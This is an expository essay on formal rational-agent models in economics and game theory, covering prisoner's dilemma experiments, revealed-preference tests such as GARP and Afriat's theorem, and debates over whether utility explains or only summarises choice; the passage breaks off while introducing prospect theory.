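# Formal models of rational agents: causal structure or internal consistency

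## What a model of a rational agent claims

A rational-agent model is a formal description of an agent that makes choices. It specifies the agent's options, its beliefs about where each option would lead, and its preferences among the results. It also assumes that the agent chooses the best option given its beliefs and preferences. Economists use such models for shoppers and firms, game theorists for bidders and for states in an arms race, and computer scientists for machines. Theorists can prove a great deal about these agents, but no proof can settle whether any actual population consists of them, or how that population would react if someone changed its circumstances. Many disputes over rational-agent models begin when someone mistakes an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

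### The parts of the model

Start with one agent and an uncertain result. The agent has a set of options. The world may be in any of several states, which the agent does not control, and each pairing of an option with a state produces an outcome. Beliefs are probabilities over the states. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option *a* is then

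EU(*a*) = Σₛ p(*s*) · u(o(*a*, *s*))

where p(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s*, o(*a*, *s*) is the outcome of taking *a* in that state, and u is the utility function. The choice rule tells the agent to take the option with the highest expected utility.

Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, describe two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting a deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare. Suppose one hunter assigns utility 2 to a share of the deer, 1 to a hare and 0 to going home with nothing, and thinks her partner is 80% likely to keep hunting the deer. Hunting deer then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and hunting hare has 1, so she hunts deer. If the utilities are instead 100, 99 and 1, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but hunting deer now has an expected utility of 80.2 and hunting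 hare has 99, so she switches to hare. Under uncertainty, the gaps between the numbers therefore matter as well as their order. In theory, an analyst measures the gaps by finding the lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent would accept in exchange for the middle one. This procedure gives no basis for comparing one person's numbers with another's.

The hunters are in a game, because the "state" each of them faces is the other's choice. A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a plan for every point at which the player might have to move, and payoffs are the utilities each player attaches to each combination of strategies. By convention, payoffs must include everything apart from beliefs that could sway a player's choice, including kindness, guilt and the wish to keep a promise. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen count this convention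 among the theory's most important.

### A prisoner's dilemma played for money

Experimenters cannot hand out utilities, so they hand out money. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had pairs of strangers choose once, at the same moment, between cooperating and defecting. In one of their games the earnings, in experimental currency with the row player's first, were:

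| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 500, 500 | 90, 600 |
| **You defect** | 600, 90 | 200, 200 |

By convention, T (600) is the amount a player earns for defecting on a cooperator, R (500) for mutual cooperation, P (200) for mutual defection and S (90) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Gächter and colleagues also required 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation earns the pair the most.

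A theorist can make three claims with this table in hand. One is a theorem: if the numbers are utilities, and neither player takes a strictly dominated action, both defect. By the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a strategy is strictly dominated if the player has another that pays more against every choice the opponent could make. Here 600 beats 500 and 200 beats 90. In expected terms, a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* gets 600*p* + 200(1 − *p*) from defecting and 500*p* + 90(1 − *p*) from cooperating. The difference is 110 − 10*p*, which is positive for every *p* from 0 to 1, so beliefs drop out. (Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.)

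Another claim, a descriptive one, is that these particular people care only about the money they take home. If so, the sums on the screen rank the outcomes in the same order as their utilities do, and the theorem applies to them. The remaining, causal claim is that more people will defect if the temptation T rises and everything else stays the same.

The causal claim conflicts with the other two. People who cared only about money and avoided dominated actions would all defect already at T = 600, so raising T to 800 could not make more of them defect. Gächter and colleagues say at the outset that the relative size of the payoffs would not matter to purely money-minded players. Temptation can affect only people who weigh money against something else, or who do not reliably take the dominant action.

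In practice, roughly half the subjects cooperate. Gächter and colleagues found cooperation rates between 28% and 64% across eight games of this form. These rates contradict the combination of the money-only description and the choice rule: either some subjects care about more than their own earnings, or some took a dominated action anyway. Individual records also conflict with that combination. Among the students who played all eight games, 25% defected every time, as money-only players should, while 8% always cooperated and 67% switched from game to game. The theorem still holds, because it is conditional and the data bear only on whether its conditions are met. The causal claim is also unaffected, because a cooperation rate at one level of temptation doesn't show what the rate would be at another.

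### The tautology dispute

One response is to deny that the cooperators were ever in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who dislikes taking advantage of a stranger has utilities that differ from the sums on her screen. Since payoffs by convention represent utilities, the theorist must then write down a different game. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the standard analysis trivial and wonders why some scholars need to deny the obvious.

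His reasoning, which Lehtinen (2011) pieces together from several of his books in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, relies on revealed preference, the method of inferring preferences from choices alone. The modeller asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated, and what he would do if he knew that she had defected. If Adam would defect in both cases, the modeller gives defection the larger payoff in both. The matrix then records that Adam's choice does not depend on what he knows about Eve, so a consistent Adam defects whatever he guesses. If someone cooperates, that shows only that the matrix was wrong. Syll's *Game Theory*, an attack on this school, opens with a passage that welcomes this consequence, saying that a game theorist would like nothing better than for his propositions to count as tautologies, "just like proper mathematical theorems".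 Syll objects that a theory protected in this way no longer describes anything.

Lehtinen accepts the conclusion that players who really have these payoffs should defect, but rejects the argument for it. No one in the game makes the choices that determine the payoffs. When Adam plays, he chooses between two gambles on Eve's move, not between the outcomes themselves. The theorist needs the rule against dominated strategies to infer what Adam chooses without knowing Eve's move from what he would choose if he knew it. Lehtinen finds that rule very compelling, but it is not a tautology, because a person could break it.

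He also reports an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or say nothing, and if he proposes, she accepts or refuses. Whether Darcy should propose depends heavily on which answer he prefers, but none of his choices could reveal that preference, because the answer is Elizabeth's to choose. Theorists can appeal instead to what Darcy would choose if the matter were up to him, but Hausman replies that they have then given up the aim of referring only to what they can observe. His reply seems right, and it weakens the tautology defence, because if payoffs are something the theorist attributes to Darcy, the attribution can be mistaken and evidence can count against it.

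Binmore himself does not extend the defence to every part of game theory. He says that backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first, could fit any behaviour if theorists were free to fill in the payoffs afterwards. Lehtinen reasonably asks why they should be allowed to do so in the prisoner's dilemma.

What an experiment can test becomes clearer with a distinction from Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*. A game protocol consists of the rules and the material consequences. A game is the protocol plus the players' preferences. Experimenters specify the protocol with care and then usually just assume the preferences. Weibull's example is a cut-down ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers either an even split of a sum or a 90/10 split, and the responder can reject the lopsided offer and leave both with nothing. The early prediction was that the proposer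 would offer 90/10 and the responder would accept. Weibull counts five hypotheses inside it:

- the responder prefers 10 to nothing;
- the responder acts on that preference;
- the proposer knows both of these facts;
- the proposer prefers 90 to 50;
- the proposer acts on that preference and knowledge.

When proposers in the ultimatum game offered fair shares and responders turned down small ones, the data showed that at least one of the model's assumptions was false, but it could have been any of them. The prisoner's dilemma requires fewer assumptions, only that subjects want nothing but money and that they act on what they want. Their beliefs about the other player are irrelevant because defecting earns more money whatever the other player does.

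Weibull's remedy is to find out subjects' preferences first. In the prisoner's dilemma, that would mean asking subjects to rank the four outcomes, keeping those who prefer the outcome of defecting whatever the other player does, and counting how many of them cooperate. That number would have to be found by experiment, because no definition fixes it in advance. But subjects who expect to play may misreport their rankings. Some people are also generous only toward others who are generous, so their preferences depend on what they learn about the other player's. Weibull imagines a younger sibling who always adopts the elder's ranking and an elder who always wants a different one, in which case there may be no stable game to write down.

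Guala (2006), in *Has game theory been refuted?*, goes further. He argues that game theory as commonly understood is not a tautology, that experiments have refuted it, and that theorists cannot absorb all the anomalies by refining the players' preferences. He does not count the familiar cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas among the refutations. Experiments on reciprocity suggest where refining preferences becomes difficult. Weibull cites results by Falk and colleagues indicating that more responders would accept the 90/10 split if the proposer's only alternative had been to keep everything. The responder faces the same final choice over the same money, but its value depends on what else the proposer could have offered. Weibull keeps the formal theory by letting utility depend on the whole context of play. A theorist who learns a player's utilities in one game may then have to learn them again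 when a single number in the game changes, which makes it harder to forecast the effect of that change.

### What happens when someone raises the temptation

According to the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. An intervention sets X from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and affects Y only through X. Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, and distinguishes it from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. The two can differ if, for example, researchers who pick high temptations also tend to write instructions with a competitive tone, because high temptation would then go with low cooperation even if temptation itself had no effect.

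The theorem also contains a "must", but a logical one. Mutual defection follows from its assumptions as the angle sum of a triangle follows from Euclid's axioms, and no step in the proof describes a cause. The inference is just as valid in reverse. If a player cooperated, then either the numbers were not her utilities or she took a dominated action, but this doesn't mean that her cooperation produced her utilities. A theorist who replaces 600 with 800 in a matrix and solves it again is comparing two mathematical objects, whereas an experimenter who makes the same replacement on a screen may change a person's utilities, her guess about the other player, or her attention. Logic does not determine how much each of these changes.

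The broadest evidence comes from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel measured temptation as (T − R)/T, the risk of cooperating as (P − S)/P and the efficiency of cooperation as (R − P)/R. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation rates in one-shot games. Temptation did so only in games that the same players repeated a finite number of times. Mengel concluded that policies that reduce the risk of cooperating look more promising than those that reduce the temptation to defect.

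That lesson is about interventions, but the data behind it compare studies whose researchers chose payoffs for their own reasons and wrote their own instructions. The result also depends on which games are included. Gächter and colleagues reran her regression on the 73 games that people played once or against randomly changing partners, and reproduced a temptation coefficient of practically zero (0.003, with a standard error of 0.080). When they kept only the 36 games that met both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, the risk effect became smaller and statistically insignificant, and the temptation coefficient moved to −0.492, with a standard error of 0.305. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a sizeable effect of temptation from no effect.

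So the experimenters intervened on T. Their eight games include four pairs that differ only in T, which is 600 in one game and 800 in the other. In one study, 162 students and 160 online workers each played all eight games, with no feedback between games. In another, 1,609 online workers each played one game chosen at random. The table gives the percentage who cooperated when T was 600 and when it was 800.

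| Payoffs held fixed | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| R 500, P 200, S 90 | 49 → 36 | 59 → 47 | 61 → 59 |
| R 500, P 200, S 20 | 45 → 38 | 60 → 40 | 64 → 53 |
| R 500, P 400, S 180 | 38 → 28 | 50 → 45 | 47 → 56 |
| R 500, P 400, S 40 | 33 → 28 | 48 → 42 | 50 → 53 |

In every pair of games, people who saw all the games cooperated less at the higher temptation. The average drop was about nine points among the students and eleven among the online workers. Among people who saw only one game, the average change was close to zero. The standard error in that study is compatible with an effect of roughly five points in either direction, but hardly with one of eleven.

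Both designs intervene on T, but they measure different effects. Raising the temptation reduces cooperation among people who can compare the game with other versions of it, but giving newcomers a high temptation instead of a low one has no detectable effect. Gächter and colleagues suggest that playing several games may teach people something, or may make them feel that they ought to respond to the one thing that keeps changing. A claim that temptation causes defection therefore needs to specify how the temptation changes and for whom. The effect of efficiency was more consistent, with cooperation rising in both designs as the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection increased. Players who cared only about money would have ignored both that gain and the temptation.

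The subjects also estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate, and those who expected cooperation cooperated more. That estimate should make no difference to a player who cares only about money. Payoffs might also affect behaviour through these estimates, since higher temptation lowered them among people who played all eight games. The experimenters set the payoffs but only recorded the beliefs, so the link between belief and choice is a correlation. People may cooperate because they expect cooperation, or cooperative people may assume that others resemble them.

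## From consistent choices to a utility function

The theorist who models the two lost hunters simply assigns them utilities. Economists justify such numbers with a representation theorem, a proof that an agent's choices or preferences obey certain axioms if and only if they maximise some function. The axioms are checkable conditions, such as the requirement that preferences not run in a circle. The function comes out of the proof, so nobody has to look inside the agent to find it.

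### Ranking lotteries

The best-known result of this kind was published in the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Their agent ranks lotteries, each of which yields one of several outcomes with known probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) lists the four axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N. Continuity means that if M ranks between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence means that if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin toss between L and N to the same toss between M and N. This must hold for any N and for any weighting of the coin that gives the first option in each toss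 some chance of coming up.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function has expected values that rank lotteries as the agent does. To construct the function, the theorist assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then measures the outcomes in between with gambles, as with the hunters. Continuity guarantees that for each of these outcomes there is a gamble between the best and worst that the agent likes equally well. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence lets the theorist replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome is now the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries where this chance is higher. Only the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

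All this assumes that the theorist knows how the agent ranks every possible lottery, which researchers never do. Andrews points out that continuity places no restriction on how an agent ranks a finite collection of options. Someone who has observed 25 choices needs a theorem that applies to finite data.

### Ranking purchases

The economist Sidney Afriat supplied one in 1967, for an agent who buys goods at changing prices. On occasion *t* the prices are pₜ and the agent buys the bundle xₜ, which costs pₜ·xₜ (each quantity times its price, added up). If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more at those prices, the agent could have bought it but chose xₜ, so the purchase directly reveals xₜ to be at least as good. If xₛ would have been strictly cheaper, the purchase reveals xₜ to be strictly better, because the agent could have bought xₛ and spent the change. Economists also chain these comparisons,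 from xₜ to a third bundle and from that bundle to xₛ.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions in these chains. If a chain runs from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ when the agent bought xₛ, so pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

By Afriat's theorem, in the form that Hal Varian later gave it, three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
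2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each purchase and every λₜ positive, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all *s* and *t*.
3. There is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the goods, for which every xₜ is a best buy among the bundles the agent could afford on occasion *t*.

The middle statement contains the Afriat inequalities. Here uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion *t*, and λₜ as the value of one more unit of money on that occasion. The utility of xₛ can then exceed that of xₜ by at most the value of the extra money xₛ would have cost on occasion *t*.

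The step from the third statement to the first is short. If a utility function fits, then a chain from xₜ to xₛ means that xₜ has at least as much utility. Had xₜ also been strictly cheaper on the day the agent bought xₛ, the agent could have bought xₜ plus a little more and done better than it did, so xₛ was not a best buy after all. The hard step is from the first statement to the second, where the proof uses the absence of contradictory chains to show that the inequalities have a solution. Once someone has the numbers, the function follows from a recipe:

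U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)]

Each purchase defines a plane, and U(x) is the height of the lowest plane at x. The inequalities ensure that no other plane is below uₜ at xₜ, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any other bundle x the agent could afford that day has pₜ·(x − xₜ) at or below zero, so its utility cannot exceed uₜ.

### Two purchases that no utility function fits

At prices (1, 2), where the first good costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, an agent buys the bundle (2, 4). At prices (2, 1), it buys (4, 2). Each time, the agent spends 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. The first purchase therefore reveals (2, 4) to be strictly better than (4, 2), and the second reveals the opposite, so the choices form a cycle.

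The Afriat inequalities lead to the same conclusion. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, which add up to 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), and that is impossible when both λs are positive. No utility function fits these purchases, so long as the agent always has some use for more. (Without that proviso the theorem would be empty, since a function that gives every bundle the same number fits any choices whatever.)

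GARP is a pass-or-fail test. Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to measure how serious a failure is. The analyst picks a fraction *e* and counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than *e* times what the agent spent. Lowering *e* removes comparisons, and the CCEI is the highest *e* at which no contradictions remain. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction remains for any *e* above 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8. Economists often interpret this as a waste of 20% of the budget.

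The CCEI can equal 1, its perfect score, even when the agent's choices violate GARP. Suppose the agent had instead bought (6, 2) at the second prices, for 14. At the first prices, (6, 2) would have cost exactly 10, the same as the bundle the agent bought. The pair still violates GARP, but any reduction in *e* removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews, who proposes GARP as a check on language models, notes this defect and proves that such ties have probability zero if a researcher draws prices at random from smooth distributions. Other economists measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the original example, a trader who bought each bundle at the prices where it cost 8 and sold it to the agent at the prices where it cost 10 would gain 4. Such measures are positive exactly when GARP fails, though they can jump when the agent's choices change slightly.

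### Some function exists

If the two bundles are exchanged, the agent buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 8, and the other bundle would have cost 10 at the same prices. The agent could not afford the other bundle in either case, so GARP holds and a utility function must exist.

Many utility functions fit the same two purchases. If *x* and *y* are the two quantities, one such function is the product *xy*. Afriat's recipe, with both *u*s set to 8 and both λs to 1, gives another, the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*. Both functions make both purchases best buys, but they can predict different choices at new prices. With prices of (1, 3) and 12 to spend, an agent who maximises the product buys (6, 2), while one who maximises the other function spends everything on the first good and buys (12, 0). The two observed purchases provide no grounds for choosing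 between these forecasts. More purchases would rule out some functions, but any finite set would leave more than one. In particular, if any function at all fits purchases from straight-line budgets, and the agent always has some use for more, then a concave function fits them too, so no such data could show that the agent's real utility is not concave.

The theorem also does not show how the purchases came about. A shopper who spends half her money on each good out of habit would also buy (4, 2) and (2, 4). Her purchases always maximize the product *xy*, even if she has never compared two bundles.

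### How often random choices pass

A test with two purchases is also easy to pass. Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend at prices (1, 2), then 10 to spend at prices (2, 1), and picks a point on each budget line at random. She violates GARP only if each pick lies inside the other budget. One third of each line lies inside the other budget, so she fails one time in nine.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed checking any GARP test by simulating a large number of agents who choose at random along each budget line. The power of the test is the share of these agents who violate the axiom. If most of them pass, a pass by a real person is poor evidence that she maximises a utility function.

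Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, ran the check on two experiments. In one, students divided money between themselves and another person, and only 9% violated GARP, against 75% of random choosers. In the other, subjects traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 44% violated GARP, against 91% of random choosers. These gaps are reassuring, but they shrink quickly once researchers forgive small violations, commonly by accepting any CCEI of 0.95 or more. On the money-sharing budgets, 41% of random choosers reach that threshold, and more than half reach 0.90.

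Uniformly random choice is a crude benchmark, however. If two budget lines never cross, no choices can produce a violation. If they cross far from the bundles that people actually choose, the test is nearly useless for those people even when Bronars's figure is reasonably high. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also simulate subjects by drawing each one's choice on a given budget from the choices that real subjects made on it. The problem is usually worse outside the laboratory. Household incomes tend to grow while relative prices stay fairly stable, so successive budget lines may hardly cross, and a family can satisfy GARP for years having had little chance to violate it.

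### Children, economists and Dutch households

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each participant received a packet of 11 pages. Each page listed between three and seven bundles of potato chips and boxes of juice, all from one budget line, and participants circled their favorite. They then went through the pages again and could change their choices. The experimenters then picked one page, offered a last chance to revise it, and gave the participant the bundle chosen on that page.

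| | Average violations, out of 11 | Average efficiency index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random draws from the participants' choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the youngest children did far better than chance, and the undergraduates did not do detectably better than the 11-year-olds. Berry, Harbaugh and Krause also report in their summary of the study that mathematical ability was not associated with rational choice. They decline to conclude that only a quarter of 7-year-olds can choose rationally, and they are right, because more people of every age would fail a harder test. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, checked the choices of 154 people, who had each chosen 50 times among bundles of three goods. Only 20 passed, though the average CCEI was 0.870.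 Pass rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, and Aguiar and Kashaev cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that the CCEI is also highly sensitive to the design of the measurement.

Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried to use economics graduate students and faculty as their standard of adult rationality. These participants knew the theory, and in interviews afterwards they said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most chose bundles at the ends of the budget lines, knowing this would guarantee that they passed the GARP test. Their choices did satisfy GARP, so a utility function over chips and juice fits them exactly, but it would be a bad guide to what these economists like to eat.

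*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each subject faced 25 budget lines and on each one divided points between a blue account and a red one, knowing that either account was equally likely to count. The computer then drew one round and paid the subject a quarter of a euro per point. The average CCEI was 0.881. About 23% of the subjects had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95. The test had the maximum possible power by Bronars's method, because all 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP. Their average CCEI was 0.659. Subjects under 35 averaged 0.920, and those 65 and over averaged 0.843.

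The finding that attracted the most interest was that households had 15–19% more wealth if the person who handled their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the CCEI. The baseline regression in the 2013 working paper covers 517 households and adjusts for income, education, occupation, age and family. Adding earlier years' income barely changed the estimate. The link is sometimes weaker with other measures of consistency. When Choi and colleagues replaced the CCEI with an index of Varian's, which scores each budget separately and uses the worst score, the coefficient was 0.472 with a standard error of 0.270, which is significant only at the 10% level.

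Choi and colleagues interpret the link as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions that influences how much wealth people accumulate. This is a causal claim, but the study didn't manipulate consistency. The computer only randomized the budget lines, which ensures that differences in consistency don't reflect systematic differences in the questions. Perhaps people who own more become more consistent because they get more practice at weighing one asset against another. The extra controls make some rival explanations less likely but don't rule out this one.

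A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices, either. Someone who put every point into the blue account on all 25 lines would have a CCEI of 1, because her choices would maximise her blue points. But on many of those lines she could have put more points into the red account instead. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, so she would have had the same chance of a larger sum. Choi and colleagues looked for such errors by adding to each subject's record a copy with the two accounts swapped, and the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. To design this check they had to know the odds and assume that people prefer more money to less, neither of which they could get from the choices alone.

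### The guest who avoids the largest slice

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that no one can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He therefore calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

Suppose a dinner guest wants as much cake as she can get but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. From a plate with a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. When the plate also holds a large slice, she takes the medium one. She has chosen small over medium and medium over small, the same cycle as in the purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2). This violates contraction consistency, the requirement that an option someone picks from a menu remain her pick when other options are removed. But she has followed one rule throughout and has no reason to regret either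 choice. She can't be told apart, from her choices alone, from a guest who cares only about cake and makes the same two choices by mistake, passing up a larger slice each time.

Manners can cause such reversals, and so can information that an added option gives about the others. A diner may order chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but switch to steak when it also lists frogs' legs, because he infers that a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can probably cook a steak.

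Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that Sen's examples depend on descriptions that omit features crucial to the choice, and that a proper description includes everything relevant to the chooser's decision. "The medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when a larger one remains" are then different options. The guest rejects the first and accepts the second, so the reversal disappears.

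Redescribing the options seems right in the cake example, but it can stop GARP and contraction consistency from ruling anything out. Both conditions apply only when the same option appears on more than one menu, and if the analyst may write any feature of the menu into the option, no option ever does. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent picked from each menu and 0 to everything else then fits any behaviour, including that of the random choosers in Bronars's simulations. Weibull's proposal to let utility depend on the whole context of play carries the same risk. Redescription needs some limit, which has to come from a view about what the agent cares about. This is the external reference that Sen said was needed.

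Budget experiments depend on such limits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a subject can violate GARP even though she maximises utility every time, if her utility depends on an unobserved factor, such as a reference point, that changes between rounds. An experimenter who scores her as inconsistent assumes that a point in the blue account is the same thing to her in round 3 as in round 20.

A redescription can still be tested if the researcher commits to it beforehand. If the guest avoids the largest slice out of politeness, she should take the second largest when the plate holds four slices, and the largest when she is eating alone. To test this, someone has to change which slices are on the plate or have her eat alone.

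## Whether utility causes choice or only summarises it

A shopper whose purchases satisfy GARP buys as though she maximised some utility function. Whether economists are also entitled to say that she bought each bundle because it gave her the most utility depends partly on which version of expected utility theory they mean. The two main versions disagree about whether utility or preference comes first.

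### Which comes first, utility or preference

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed expected-utility theory in 1738, started from utility. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, describes Bernoulli's version as a procedure in which the decision maker actually calculates the expected utility of every available lottery and chooses the one with the highest. The choice results from the utilities and probabilities.

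Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries. Their agent chooses the lottery she likes best without using a utility function, which the theorist constructs afterwards from her preferences. In this version, saying that the agent prefers a lottery because it has a higher expected utility explains her preference by a summary of it.

The two functions can also differ. Suppose $50 would give a woman half the satisfaction of $100, but she dislikes gambling so much that she would give up a sure $50 only for at least a 70% chance of $100. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100, Bernoulli's function gives $50 a utility of 0.5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gives it 0.7, because their method also counts her dislike of risk. If she followed Bernoulli's procedure, she would give up the $50 for any chance of $100 above 50%.

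### The billiard player

In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage argued that expected utility theory doesn't assume that people consciously calculate expected utilities. They held that people choose as if they did, and that it doesn't matter whether psychologists can find any sign of the calculation. This is the standard defence of an as-if model, which is meant to reproduce an agent's choices, whether or not the agent goes through its steps.

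Friedman's best-known illustration, from a 1953 essay, is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming that he judges the angles exactly, solves the equations of motion and hits the ball accordingly, although nobody thinks he does this. Friedman trusted the prediction because a player who did not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

This is a good argument about experts on a familiar table. But if someone replaced the cloth overnight with a slower one, a player who solved equations would put in the new friction and play as well as before, while a player who learned by practice would hit his shots too softly until he adjusted. Their earlier shots could have looked the same, so an economist who had seen only those shots wouldn't know which forecast to make. The argument also requires some process that removes bad players, and it isn't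 obvious what would do that for people choosing a pension.

### Mindless economics

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this lack of interest in mechanisms a rule for their discipline. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the essay: only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory; two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

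Gul and Pesendorfer's best argument is that economic models relate what people choose to their incentives and opportunities but do not describe how people choose, so no brain scan can contradict them. Caplan (2006), in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, grants that evidence about one subject cannot refute a theory about an unrelated one, just as a study of cats could not refute a theorem about prime numbers. He objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics and psychology that unrelated by definition. His objection seems right, because if two theories fit every choice so far but imply different reactions to something new, evidence about how people choose can help an economist decide between them before the new thing happens.

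Dietrich and List add that the evidence for a theory is not the same as its content, just as archaeologists dig up pots but have theories about how people lived. No science fixes its evidence permanently, since better instruments keep revealing things that earlier researchers could only postulate. Schipper, in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of it have content that no choice procedure could reveal. In Hausman's example, Darcy's preference about Elizabeth's answer seems to be something that no choice procedure could reveal.

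### Preferences as states of mind

Gul and Pesendorfer's position is a form of behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour. Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind that cause behaviour. Hausman defines preferring one option to another as judging it better after taking everything relevant into account. Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons, which nobody observes directly either. They argue that if the best theories of a subject refer to something, scientists should provisionally accept that it exists.

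In one of their examples, Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants a coffee and believes that there is none in the office. If a colleague tells him that the office has coffee after all, a mentalist can predict that he will change his belief, still want coffee, and stay in the office. A list of his past trips alone does not provide this prediction.

Moscati replies that decision theory has no single best theory to interpret literally. Some theorists posit preferences and others simple rules of thumb, while psychologists explain the same choices by emotions, personality and intelligence. An economist who accepted as real whatever each respectable theory posits would end up with incompatible accounts of the same mind.

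Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading of preference without being hostile to psychology in general. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify the causes of choice can cover all of these cases, provided the choices are consistent. Mentalists would have to restrict decision theory to creatures with the right sort of mind.

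She also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be plausible states of mind. To keep someone's choices consistent, a theorist may have to attribute to that person a preference for drinking coffee in the morning when she is not running late and enough is left for her flatmate. An ordinary explanation is that she likes coffee and cares about her flatmate. The dinner guest of the last section is similar. Neumann's redescription gives her a preference about "the medium slice when it is the largest", but she presumably chooses as she does because she likes cake and dislikes seeming greedy.

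This is a strong objection to reading every preference in a model as a mental state. It doesn't remove the need for mental states altogether, and Thoma doesn't claim it does. She accepts that theorists must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, or Franz will look inconsistent whenever he hears some news. Forecasting from a black box is also risky when an intervention affects only some causes of choice. For example, a new label on a packet may sway a shopper who deliberates but not one who buys out of habit.

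Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, doubts that the two camps are sharply divided. Dietrich and List are functionalists, meaning that they define a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour. Clarke argues that hypotheses about states defined this way amount to hypotheses about how a person would respond to various inputs. If so, it matters a great deal which inputs a researcher can vary. Economists usually vary prices and menus, but they could vary other inputs too.

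### Psychological models may be as-if models too

Behavioural economists have often said that their models predict better because they describe how people really decide. Their leading model for gambles is prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and replace each probability with a decision weight. If the weighting function squares probabilities, for instance, a 50% chance of a gain counts as 25%.

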